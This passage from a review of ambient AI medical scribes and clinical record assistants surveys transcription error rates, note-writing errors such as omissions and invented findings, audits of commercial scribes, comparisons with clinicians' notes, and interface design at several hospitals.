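*MedWER* (Behling, 2026) takes a simpler approach and calculates the error rate only for words on a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. A term of several words counts as one unit. If the recogniser writes "insulin lispro" for "insulin glargine", a different insulin, the whole term counts as wrong, even though half the words are right. In one set of mock consultations, only 2.7% of the words were medical terms, so a recogniser could get many of them wrong and still have a low overall error rate.

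The fixed list makes results easy to reproduce, but it leaves out laboratory tests and most bacteria, and its drug names are Canadian. It also ignores ordinary words, so if the recogniser dropped the "don't" from the sentence about chest pain, the medical error rate would be zero. A hospital could use MedWER to compare how well recognisers handle drug names, but it would need a separate test for negations, doses and units.

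### Accents, languages and speech disorders

Kuhn cites research in which recognisers transcribed Black patients less accurately than White patients during home care visits. In India, Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2025), in *ASR Under the Stethoscope*, tested eight recognisers on 162 real psychiatric interviews, which staff had recorded on phones in busy wards and clinics. Three of them show the range of word error rates:

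| Recogniser | Indian English | Hindi | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2% | 18.5% | 35.0% |
| Sarvam | 34.3% | 39.0% | 54.4% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 46.8% | 71.7% | 98.6% |

Newer recognisers may do better, but the choice of product matters a great deal. Sarvam, an Indian recogniser, had a median error rate of 56.8% for patients, whose symptoms the transcript should record, and 50.5% for doctors. The rate was also higher for patients without a university degree. Part of the gap between patients and doctors may come from where the phone was placed.

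Hospitals in India have little independent evidence for choosing a scribe. Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India*, surveyed the available datasets and interviewed staff at four organisations that build or deploy scribes there. They found no large public benchmark of real Indian consultations. These visits often last about two minutes, relatives speak for the patient, and people switch languages mid-sentence. Each organisation used its own data and measures, so a hospital can't compare their claims.

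In *DASHA*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) worked with recordings from rural primary care in a mixture of Hindi and English. The error rate they report also counts a correct word as wrong if the software assigns it to the wrong speaker. Training on recordings from the same setting cut this rate from 25.7% to 19.6%, by far the largest gain of any step. Every system made more errors on English words inside Hindi speech than on words overall. Improving only the diarisation, which identifies who is speaking when, made an LLM slightly worse at listing patients' conditions. Better diarisation helped only once the speech recogniser had improved too. A hospital should therefore test the whole system after changing any part of it.

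*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a paper by the developer of a telephone assistant, reports that speech recognisers transcribed the Spanish "sí" (yes) as the letter "C" or the word "sea". It also reports that general-purpose Arabic recognisers often had error rates above 30% on drug names.

Dysarthria, unclear speech caused by weak or poorly controlled muscles, is common after strokes and in several neurological diseases. In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025), Whisper's error rate was 1.6% for mild dysarthria, but every system got much worse as severity increased. *Automated analysis of spoken language differentiates multiple system atrophy from Parkinson's disease* found an error rate of 37.9% for people with multiple system atrophy, which often affects speech severely, and less than 15%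 for those with Parkinson's disease. An average over all patients would hide this difference, so hospitals with stroke or neurology wards should measure error rates for these patients separately.

### Interpreters

An ambient AI scribe records both the original words and the interpreter's translation, but it can still copy the interpreter's mistakes into its notes. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) acted out five visits in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreter errors. Of the two commercial scribes tested, one carried 11 of the errors into its notes and the other carried 12. Errors in translating the patient's words got through most often, in eight of ten cases with one scribe and all ten with the other.

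In one visit, the patient said in Spanish that he didn't hear well and had ringing in one ear. The interpreter mentioned only the ringing, and one scribe's note included the phrase "no other hearing problems". But the same scribe sometimes included details that an interpreter had left out, such as a child's wheezing, presumably taken from the Spanish.

A correct note can also hide an interpreter's error. A clinician recommended two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter said every four. Both notes had six hours, so the researchers did not count this as an error that reached the notes. The patient would still go home expecting to take six doses a day instead of four, and nobody could tell from the note. The study was small and used scribes from August 2025, so its percentages are rough.

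### Speech that nobody spoke

In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from a research collection on aphasia, a language disorder. As Zolkepli recounts, about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these invented passages, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence. Invented passages were more common for speakers who paused for longer.

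Whisper produces text one piece at a time, much as an LLM does. When the audio provides little information, it tends to continue with plausible text instead of stopping. Newer tests isolate this problem by using audio without speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. Zolkepli found that Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of quiet room sound and 97.0% of 600 music clips. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test in which Whisper produced text for 40.3% of clips without speech. The results vary with the clips and with whether a lone full stop counts as text. They aren't comparable with the 1% from 2024, because those recordings contained speech. But consultations do include silences, such as when the physician listens to the patient's chest.

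Making a speech recogniser invent less text is easy, but doing so without losing real speech is harder. One Malay version of Whisper, trained partly on audio without speech, wrote words for only 16.7% of the quiet clips, but it recovered just 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for the standard model. Zolkepli then trained Whisper on audio without speech and on synthetic speech containing the phrases it tends to invent. The best version wrote words for 2.4% of the quiet clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, but it still wrote words for 47.8% of a set of real recordings without voices. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that adjusting Whisper's internal signals instead cut the rate of invented text on audio without speech from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small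 loss of accuracy on speech.

Commercial scribes may use other speech recognisers or remove silence before transcribing. A hospital can test a product by recording an empty room for ten minutes and seeing what it writes.

### Remedies and their costs

A closer microphone is often the cheapest improvement. In open air, halving the distance from mouth to microphone raises the voice by about 6 dB relative to the noise, slightly more than one step in the noise experiment. Echoes usually make the gain smaller indoors. Someone has to position, charge and clean the microphone, and one on the physician's side of the desk will pick up the physician's voice best. Elsayed (2026), in *Socio-Technical Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems*, recommends testing in the hospital's own rooms, with the usual devices and several people talking.

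Training a speech recogniser on medical speech helps it recognise medical terms but may not help it transcribe conversation. In Behling's tests, MedASR, which was trained on physicians' dictation, got 18.6% of medical terms wrong on recordings full of drug names, compared with 30.6% for the next-best recogniser. On mock consultations, its overall word error rate was 42.8%, about twice that of the general recognisers. Training on local conversations should work better, as it did for Baroudi and colleagues, but people must transcribe the recordings first. Kumar and colleagues estimate that transcription takes five to eight hours per hour of audio. At that rate, the roughly 21 hours that Baroudi and colleagues used for training would take at least 100 hours to transcribe.

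Confidence marks highlight words that the recogniser gave a low probability. They could direct a clinician to a doubtful drug name, but they can't highlight a missing word, and an invented sentence may get a high probability because its wording is common. If the software marks too many words, clinicians will probably ignore the marks.

Keeping the audio lets a clinician replay a doubtful passage, which is the only sure way to find a "don't" that the transcript missed after the visit is over. But voices can identify people, and recordings often include family matters that don't belong in the medical record. Kuhn warns that stored recordings may also become relevant in lawsuits. Deleting the audio soon after the clinician signs the note would reduce these risks but prevent later checks. Patients need to know about the recording in either case.

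Reading back a key fact takes only a few seconds. If the physician says, "So you take 15 milligrams of methotrexate once a week," the patient can correct her, and the recogniser gets the dose a second time in a voice it will probably transcribe more accurately. Kuhn also advises clinicians to say examination findings aloud and to restate the final version when a fact changes during the visit. A two-minute consultation may leave time to repeat only the drugs, doses and allergies.

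Jiang and colleagues tested a safeguard that works after transcription. The LLM had to attach a verbatim quotation from the transcript to each safety-critical field, such as allergies. The same LLM then removed unsupported content. Finally, a simple program discarded any quotation that did not appear word for word in the transcript, and emptied the field if no quotation remained. Unsafe outputs fell from 91.5% to 71.0% with the loudest background speech, and from 40.4% to 33.5% with the loudest steady noise. The test doesn't show how much each step contributed.

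The filter leaves more fields empty, and a clinician may read an empty allergy field as "no allergies" unless the screen explains why it is empty. The filter also checks quotations against the transcript, not the audio. If the transcript drops a negation, the filter would accept "I get pain in my chest" as an exact quotation from a patient who had said the opposite. Linking each quotation to the matching seconds of audio would let the clinician hear the missing word, if the hospital had kept the recording.

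## From transcript to clinical note

Even a perfect transcript can lead to a wrong note. A fifteen-minute visit may run to 2,000 words, including false starts and small talk, and the LLM has to condense them to about a page under fixed headings. Many scribes use the SOAP format, which has sections for what the patient reports (subjective), examination findings and test results (objective), the likely diagnosis (assessment) and the plan. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that writing a note requires judgement about what is relevant, while a transcript only has to be faithful to what people said.

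### How a correct transcript becomes a wrong note

Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024), in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, tested the writing step on its own. They gave ChatGPT-4 professional transcripts of 14 simulated visits and had it write each note three times. The notes averaged 23.6 errors per case, and 86% of the errors were omissions. In a pneumonia case, for example, a note left out the physician's recommendation to admit the patient to hospital.

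Other errors came from inference. One note described the weight loss of a patient with a breast mass as intentional, although nobody had said so. Unexplained weight loss can be a sign of cancer, so adding "intentional" could make a worrying symptom look harmless.

The LLM also has to rearrange the conversation. Suppose a patient describes a fall, and ten minutes later mentions that everything went dark just before it. If the note puts the fall under injuries and the blackout under other symptoms, the next clinician may assume that the patient tripped. The LLM may also fill in stock phrases for things that never happened. Its training text probably contains many notes with "lungs clear" under the physical examination heading, so it may write that when nobody listened to the lungs.

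Some findings never reach the transcript. If a physician feels an enlarged liver and says nothing, the scribe cannot record it. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), says physicians have to narrate their examinations, according to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026). The University of Edinburgh review covered in that article found that notes also omit patients' concerns, gestures and silences.

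The researchers used ChatGPT-4, which is long out of date, and gave it a one-sentence instruction, so current commercial scribes should make fewer errors. But the errors also varied between versions of the same note, and only 53% of the facts on the researchers' checklist were correct in all three versions. This inconsistency makes it hard for a physician to learn which parts to check.

### Types of error

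*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) sorts note errors into four types: omissions, additions (roughly, hallucinations), wrong outputs (inaccuracies), and irrelevant or misplaced text. Text of the last type is true but belongs in another part of the note or not in the note at all.

In one study, medical residents and researchers read aloud scripts based on 11 real visits, and two commercial AI scribes drafted notes from the readings. The residents found 127 errors across 31 of the 44 drafts. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

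### An audit of three commercial scribes

In their August 2026 audit, *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, labelled A, B and C. Fifty-seven consultations were recordings of UK clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated US visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40 themselves. Scribes B and C received audio. Scribe A received the transcript and produced each note in two formats, so the three scribes produced 565 notes in total.

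LLMs did most of the checking. Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of mistake and once for anything else. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then separately checked each of these against the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject it if they reasonably could. GPT-5.4 decided when they disagreed.

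This left 618 verified findings, which amount to about 265 distinct errors because several searches often found the same one. At least one finding remained in 177 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6%). The share was 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C. Fox and colleagues warn against ranking the products because Scribe A had no audio to mishear. Its 60 faulty notes are therefore the audit's best evidence that a scribe can introduce errors at the writing step alone.

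The largest group of findings, 111 of the 618, concerned allergies and medication. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but Scribe B's note listed an aspirin allergy. Aspirin is an early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a clinician who trusted the note might withhold a drug the patient needed. In another case, a clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but Scribe B recorded half that dose.

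Scribes B and C also recorded physical examinations in ten remote consultations where none could have taken place. In one telephone call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. Scribe C's note still had a physical examination section that described the patient's rash. A later reader would think a clinician had seen the rash, when the patient had only described it.

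Scribe A's most common failure was to drop the diagnosis. One clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the advice that followed but not the diagnosis. All three products sometimes recorded a plan as something already done, such as a heart tracing that the patient still had to book. In one visit, a clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to an arm brace, but notes from two products listed the splint.

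None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which probably raised the error rate. When a name was inaudible or nobody had mentioned the patient's sex, the scribes often made one up. Scribe C named one patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. A scribe connected to the record could fill in such details correctly. If invented identities and calendar dates are not counted, the share of notes with a verified failure falls to 24.8%.

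Clinicians checked a small sample of the findings. A physician co-author agreed with 20 of 21, and an independent clinician agreed with 12 of 12. But their samples also included 13 possible errors that the LLMs had rejected, and the two clinicians judged all of them genuine. Either the LLMs were stricter than clinicians would be, or clinicians tend to agree with any plausible criticism of a note, and the samples don't show which.

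Fox, the lead author, works at Composo, which builds commercial tools for evaluating AI and could benefit if hospitals worry about errors in notes. However, the audit used none of the company's products, and the researchers published their instructions and all 618 findings. They did not publish the notes or name the scribes, so outsiders can repeat the method but can't fully recheck the results.

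### How the counting standard changes the result

Fox and colleagues also measured how much their strictness had affected the count. They took 1,295 possible errors from 115 of the notes and had Claude Opus 5 judge them under two instructions. The strict instruction was to reject a possible error if it could be a paraphrase, a normal documentation habit, a justified inference or clinically unimportant, and to reject it when in doubt. The lenient one was to accept an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if minor.

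Claude Opus 5 verified 9.3% of the possible errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. The share of notes with at least one verified error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Under the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in 54.8% of the notes, about twice the share that Claude Opus 5 did.

The lenient figure is probably a better guide to how much a careful editor would change, and the strict figure to how many notes contain a mistake that is hard to excuse. None of these figures is the true error rate. The strict count can miss real errors because it includes only those flagged in the first search.

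The standard also affects which types of error seem common:

| Share of all errors | Biro, product A | Biro, product B | Fox and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 83% | 54% | 23.1% |
| Addition | 4% | 11% | 29.3% |
| Wrong output | 6% | 10% | 33.5% |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | 6% | 25% | 7.4% |

Another 6.6% of the audit's findings did not fit any of the four types. The audit's low share of omissions doesn't show that scribes have stopped leaving things out, because the judges had to reject doubtful cases, and whether a missing fact belonged in the note is often debatable. The judges verified only 6.1% of possible omissions, compared with 24.6% of possible fabrications.

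They also rejected an omission if the fact appeared anywhere else in the note, which explained 10 of the 40 rejections the researchers examined. If a note mentions a penicillin allergy in the middle of a paragraph about a childhood illness but leaves the allergy field empty, this rule does not count the allergy as omitted. A physician who checks only the allergy field before prescribing would still miss it.

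### Physicians' ratings of their own notes

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports a much more reassuring figure from a pilot at the University of California, Davis in July and August 2024. Thirty-one volunteer physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts from their own visits, usually on the same day. They looked for four kinds of problem and scored the risk of each from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent harm if uncorrected).

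Omissions affected 18% of the notes and hallucinations 11.5%. Another 9.3% had what the study calls accidental inclusions, where the scribe misused something people really said, such as by listing a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Four notes (1.1%) raised concerns about bias.

The study's main result is that 94.7% of notes had no significant errors, defined as those scored 4 or 5. The other 19 notes contained mistakes such as an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. If the same rate held for all 7,545 notes, about 400 drafts would have contained a significant error before editing.

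The cut-off for "significant" is high. Physicians gave a score of 3 to a false statement that a patient was on methadone, so this error would not have counted. Counting every error with a score of 1 or more raises the share of affected notes from 5.3% to 32%. This is close to the 31.3% in the three-scribe audit, but the match is a coincidence because the two studies used different products, consultations, judges and definitions.

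The physicians had an advantage over an LLM judge because they had met the patients and knew what mattered. But they worked from memory, so they could easily have missed an omission if they had forgotten the same detail. They were also early adopters, and most rated fewer than the 20 notes requested. Of 960 notes with editing data, physicians left 14.9% unchanged, though the data don't show whether those notes contained errors.

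### Notes written by clinicians

Whether an AI scribe makes records worse depends on what clinicians would have written without it. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for US veterans, compared the two using audio recordings of five simulated primary care visits. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the recordings, and 30 raters scored them without knowing who or what had written them.

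Clinicians' notes scored higher than those of AI scribes in all five cases. The gap was largest in a back pain case with background noise, where clinicians averaged 43.8 out of 50 and scribes 20.3 (epocrates, *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care*, 2026). It was much smaller for chest pain (42.2 and 34.8) and heart failure (38.4 and 32.8). Scribes lost the most points on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness (HealthDay, 2026).

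In the larger study, the clinicians had the same audio as the scribes, but they had no patient to look after and nobody waiting to be seen. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an outpatient trial, compared a scribe's notes with clinicians' usual notes for the same appointments and found the opposite result. The scribe's notes averaged 37.06 out of 40, compared with 34.6 for the clinicians' notes. They scored higher for thoroughness and organisation but slightly lower for accuracy. With only 18 pairs of notes, the trial can't outweigh the larger study, but it suggests that scribes compare better with what clinicians write on a normal working day than with what they write in a test.

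Both studies used versions of the PDQI-9 rating scale, which may not be very reliable. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which two sets of ratings of the same 220 emergency department notes had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would be perfect. The veterans' study also scored unedited drafts. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow not involved in the study, said in an article on The Hospitalist's website that research had yet to examine the edited notes that enter the record.

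Studies that compare clinicians' own notes with recordings of visits also find many errors. Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, filmed 49 visits at veterans' clinics that did not use scribes. Nearly half of the notes contained information or observations that the researchers could not find in the transcripts, and most of the issues that patients raised were missing from the notes. The researchers think templates are a likely cause, because they can insert standard examination findings that the clinician then fails to correct. An LLM that adds examination findings to the note for a telephone call makes the same kind of error.

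Weiner and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which actors posed as patients and secretly recorded 105 visits. The physicians' notes left out 455 findings and included 181 false ones, or about four omissions and two false findings per visit. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, observers followed nine emergency physicians through 180 encounters. According to UCLA Health's *Half of content in physicians' notes may be inaccurate, study finds*, up to half of the content in those physicians' notes may have been inaccurate. However, the observers were not physicians and may have missed some of what happened.

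The best evidence from hospital wards comes from *Lost in transcription* (Treloar, Ting and colleagues, 2025), a study of 135 filmed surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals. On these rounds a senior doctor talks and an intern usually writes the note. Of 1,230 major points, such as a change of diet or a plan for surgery, the notes omitted 28.3% and got 4.1% wrong. One patient said she still felt nauseous, but her note recorded that she denied nausea. Another patient's surgeon wanted a urinary catheter removed, but the plan in the note was to leave it in. Individual interns' accuracy on major points ranged from 35.5% to 88.9%.

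These results suggest that it is unreasonable to demand error-free scribes, but they don't show that scribes are safer. To show that, researchers would need to judge scribe and physician notes from the same visits by the same standard. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's own study that did this and found hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

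| Study | Who judged the notes | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues, strict | LLMs with the transcript | Errors the judges could not reasonably reject | 31.3% of scribes' notes |
| Fox and colleagues, lenient | An LLM with the transcript | Anything worth correcting | 96.5% of scribes' notes |
| Biro | Residents who had read the script aloud | Any error | 70% of scribes' notes |
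| Taylor | The patient's own physician, from memory | Errors with a risk score of 1 or more | 32% of scribes' notes |
| Taylor | The patient's own physician, from memory | Errors with a risk score of 4 or 5 | 5.3% of scribes' notes |
| Treloar and colleagues | Researchers with film of the ward round | Major points missing or wrong | 32.4% of points in interns' cases |

The rates in this table depend on the judge and the threshold, and the last row counts points instead of notes. The table therefore does not show that the Davis scribe was safer than the three in the audit, or that interns perform about as well as scribes.

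The same notes can have a low hallucination rate per sentence and a much higher one per note, so a vendor could truthfully advertise the first figure while a critic quotes the second. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences, which found a hallucination rate of 1.47%. If a note has 30 sentences and hallucinations occur independently, the chance that it contains at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰, or about 36%.

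A hospital comparing scribes should give them the same consultations, apply the same written standard to every note, and use a large enough sample. Fox and colleagues' strict estimate from 115 notes was 27.8%, with a confidence interval of 20.5% to 36.6%, which is too wide to distinguish two products whose true rates differ by ten percentage points.

### Errors that clinicians report

Hospitals can also learn from the complaints that clinicians send while they work. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied comments that UCSF physicians submitted through the Abridge app between June 2024 and October 2025. The data covered 50,123 patient visits to 470 physicians, only 55 of whom left written comments, 467 in all. After setting aside 77 comments that didn't concern safety, the researchers used software to group the rest by topic and checked the groups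 by hand.

Medication errors formed the largest group, with 72 comments (18.5%). Physicians reported misspelled drug names, wrong doses and vague instructions, including some about how to reduce a drug gradually. A draft with only "reduce steroid" would give the patient and the pharmacist no schedule, and stopping certain drugs too quickly can cause withdrawal or bring the illness back.

Another 59 comments (15.1%) described missing details from conversations about surgery, diagnoses and examination findings. If a note lists an operation but leaves out the risks that the patient and surgeon discussed, a colleague can't tell why the patient chose the operation. Two further groups, together 15.4% of comments, concerned the history and the plan, where scribes had left out diagnoses or added conditions that the patient didn't have. In 37 comments (9.5%), physicians described mix-ups such as statements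 attributed to the wrong person.

Comments came from 0.93% of visits, but this is not an error rate, because many physicians probably correct errors without reporting them and some report far more than others. One physician sent 151 comments. A group of 67 about missing sleep symptoms and sleep centre phone numbers seems to come mainly from one sleep specialist, so it doesn't show that the scribe is worse at sleep medicine than at other specialties.

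A separate survey of 279 physicians, most of whom used other scribes, produced similar complaints, including wrong immunisation records and invented examination findings. Some physicians also said their scribe prevented mistakes they used to make when they typed and listened at the same time.

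## Interface design and fit with clinical work

The design of an assistant's screen affects whether clinicians use it and how easily they make mistakes with it. Even a correct answer can mislead a clinician who has opened the assistant in the wrong patient's chart or searched only the last two years of records. A clinician may also copy an answer into a note without the link that would let a colleague check it.

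### Where the assistant opens

If an assistant runs outside the patient record, the clinician has to sign in again, find the patient again and copy text between windows, with a risk each time of pasting it into the wrong chart. *For the record* cites a comparison of scribes in which signing in and starting took four to seven steps, and with most products, clinicians had to copy the note and paste it into the record.

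The assistant at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan began running on the hospital's network in September 2026. It does not yet connect to patient records, so staff give it exported files. Enda, Saito and colleagues plan to add the connection (*The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents*, 2026). Until then, its answers about a patient cannot reflect changes made to the records after the export.

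Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, put its assistant inside Epic. Yuksel and colleagues wanted it to open from the record, look familiar to ChatGPT users, and appear only when a clinician asked for it. In a one-month pilot, 28 senior physicians from nine specialties held 482 conversations with it. The researchers report that 18 physicians used it daily and five stopped after trying it, but "daily" is probably an overstatement. Active physicians averaged 2.32 conversations a day. If that average covers only the days they used it, the 18 daily users averaged fewer than 12 days of use each.

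The hospital then opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. Between 8 May and 13 October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations, and 561 of them used it at least once a week.

| Main task | Pilot (482 conversations) | Whole hospital (14,910) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding specific information | 29.2% | 36.8% |
| Summarising | 29.5% | 26.5% |
| Drafting notes | 15.1% | 20.7% |
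| Diagnosis or other decision support | 25.1% | 11.0% |
| Other | 1.0% | 5.0% |

The share for decision support more than halved, but the two phases used slightly different categories, and the later users included nurses and students. The figures show that many clinicians will use an assistant inside the record, but not how much its placement there affected use, because nobody at Saint-Luc used the same assistant outside the record. The researchers also chose not to measure time saved or patients' outcomes.

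Duke Health's assistant, Scout, opens from a menu or sidebar in the patient's chart. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* that Scout had an average of 2.9 new users a day before Duke launched it across the health system in Epic on 9 July 2026, and 61 a day over the next 29 days. The launch also gave thousands more clinicians access, so the new location in the chart explains only part of the increase.

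### Choosing the patient and the dates

An assistant built into the health record can identify the patient from the open chart. At Saint-Luc, Epic gives the assistant a temporary key that works only for that patient and only for data the user is already allowed to see. Scout also ties each request to one patient. Duke's security testers tried to extract other patients' data and failed.

These controls stop the software from mixing up patients, but they can't prevent a clinician with two charts open from typing a question into the wrong one. Neither hospital reports how often that happens. Showing the patient's name and age beside every answer would be a simple precaution.

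Limiting a search to certain dates can also hide older events, in both ChatEHR and Scout. Scout once had an option to search a patient's whole history, and clinicians chose it for 31.7% of tasks in May 2026. These searches cost a median of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for a 30-day search. Duke phased the option out by July and offered a two-year window instead, though users can still search everything by entering the dates themselves. Yeh and colleagues don't report whether omissions became more common after the change. They say prices for the LLMs Scout uses have fallen by more than 70% since its first deployment, which weakens the case for limiting searches.

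Saint-Luc's assistant automates most of this choice. It retrieves up to 20 of the hospital's own documents, stopping at 50,000 characters, and can also retrieve the ten most recent documents of certain types from a regional network. An old letter can therefore be left out even if the clinician set no date limit. The screen lists the retrieved documents, but the clinician would have to notice that one was missing. The early Epic tool that Kahl and colleagues tested in San Diego instead let clinicians pick the notes from a list. This makes the scope obvious, but it works well only if clinicians already know which notes matter.

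The Hokkaido assistant never passes the LLM an automatic excerpt of an attached file. If the full text doesn't fit, the LLM has to work through the file with other tools. Enda and colleagues chose this design so that the LLM would not answer from part of a document as if it had read all of it, but they did not test whether this works. A simpler safeguard is to state the scope in the answer, because "no serious bleeding in notes since December 2024" is much harder to misread than "no serious bleeding".

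### Asking the question

Clinicians mostly don't use Saint-Luc's chat window for back-and-forth conversation. They sent 20,225 messages in 14,910 conversations, so they sent only one message in at least 64% of them.

During Duke's study, Scout processed each request separately, so an early misunderstanding could not affect later answers, but a follow-up such as "and before that?" would not have worked. Users can save a request as a "SmartTask" and recall it by typing a full stop and its name. SmartTasks made up 19.0% of requests, and in another 26.5% clinicians reused the same wording for several patients without saving it. Saved requests were more detailed, with 94.2% specifying the form of the output, compared with 41.2% of one-off requests. Yeh and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the answers were better.

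A saved request is easier to test than an improvised one. In April 2026, clinicians evaluating a saved request for discharge summaries noticed that the LLM sometimes misread doses described in prose and added them up incorrectly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the documentation conventions could spot the mistake. Duke changed the request so that the LLM had to copy medication details word for word and could not calculate doses, and later applied the rule to all of Scout. No faulty summary had reached a patient's chart, but if the clinicians had missed the problem, every user of the saved request could have repeated it.

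Some tools prepare a summary before the clinician asks a question. In a survey reported in *The Daily Dose* (2026), 27% of radiation oncology clinicians estimated that automatic summaries saved them at least ten minutes a day. Measured savings can be smaller. In *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, the average time that 17 clinicians spent reviewing the chart fell by 18 seconds per visit after they got the tool, from 3 minutes 22 seconds to 3 minutes 4 seconds. The study had no control group, and the clinicians who were slowest at first improved most, which can happen by chance when starting times are unusually high. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, a registered trial that randomises 284 outpatient physicians to Epic's summaries or usual care, should give a better estimate.

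No trial seems to have directly compared fixed requests with free chat, so the main argument for fixed requests is that they are easier to test.

### Waiting for the answer

Scout's median response time was 39.9 seconds, and one answer in ten took more than 153 seconds. Most of ChatEHR's answers arrived in under 20 seconds. At Saint-Luc, one physician in the pilot complained of getting no response after three minutes. The hospital lets users switch off the LLM's reasoning step to get a faster answer, but Yuksel and colleagues don't report how this affects accuracy.

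A 40-second wait hardly matters to a physician preparing for tomorrow's clinic. An emergency physician may turn to another patient while the assistant works and then read the answer with the wrong person in mind, or she may give up and rely on memory. Both risks are plausible, but none of these studies measured them. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) warns that response times of several minutes may not suit visits in which a clinician has several questions.

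Preparing an answer in advance removes the wait but can leave out the newest results. Scout instead uses a faster method for simple questions and a longer search for complex ones. A progress message that names the documents already searched might also help, but its effect has not been measured.

### Links to the source

Scout attaches a citation to each claim in its answer. Clicking the citation opens an "evidence card" with the laboratory value or note passage that the claim came from, so the clinician doesn't have to search a ten-page letter for one sentence.

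Gao, Balu and colleagues, in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, tested it with 20 physicians, nurses and other staff from seven specialties. Each participant completed a form about ten patients they didn't know, five with Scout and five with the record alone, in random order. The average time per patient fell from 9.67 minutes to 6.03, or by 37.6%, including the wait for Scout's answers. Senior physicians then scored the completed forms from 0 to 10 without knowing which ones involved Scout:

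| Difference with Scout | Points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +0.84 | 0.44 to 1.24 |
| Accuracy | +0.20 | −0.20 to 0.61 |
| Relevance | +0.05 | −0.33 to 0.43 |

Participants found the work less demanding with Scout but no less frustrating, and they thought they had performed slightly worse. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel surer of facts they have found themselves, and that checking also takes effort. Some doubt may be healthy in someone signing off on work done by software.

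The trial compared all of Scout with the record alone, so it can't show how much the links contributed. It also didn't measure how often participants opened the evidence cards or caught a wrong claim. All participants filled in a fixed form, so the savings may differ for open questions.

A link can also lead to a real sentence that is no longer true. When the researchers checked 187 of Scout's claims by hand, six lacked proper support. Two were correct but poorly cited, and the others included claims based on old information that newer notes contradicted. A clinician who clicked on one of these outdated claims would find a passage that agreed with it, so the card needs to show the passage's date prominently.

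Clinicians seem to care where a summary's links to the record appear, but there is little evidence that the position changes their results. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), eight physicians answered questions about patients with heart failure. They averaged 9.45 minutes per patient with a summary and the record, and 10.30 minutes with the record alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy was about the same. The summary listed its references at the bottom, and physicians asked for links that appeared when they hovered over the text. But they relied on the summary alone for 69.5% of the questions, so they might often have ignored better-placed links.

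*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) tested a more convenient design. Clicking a sentence in an AI-generated summary opens the original note beside it, scrolls to the closest matching sentence and highlights it. Forty-six clinicians and medical students gave the design an average usability score of 86 out of 100. The study didn't measure time saved or errors caught, and two of its three authors work at a company, Abstractive Health.

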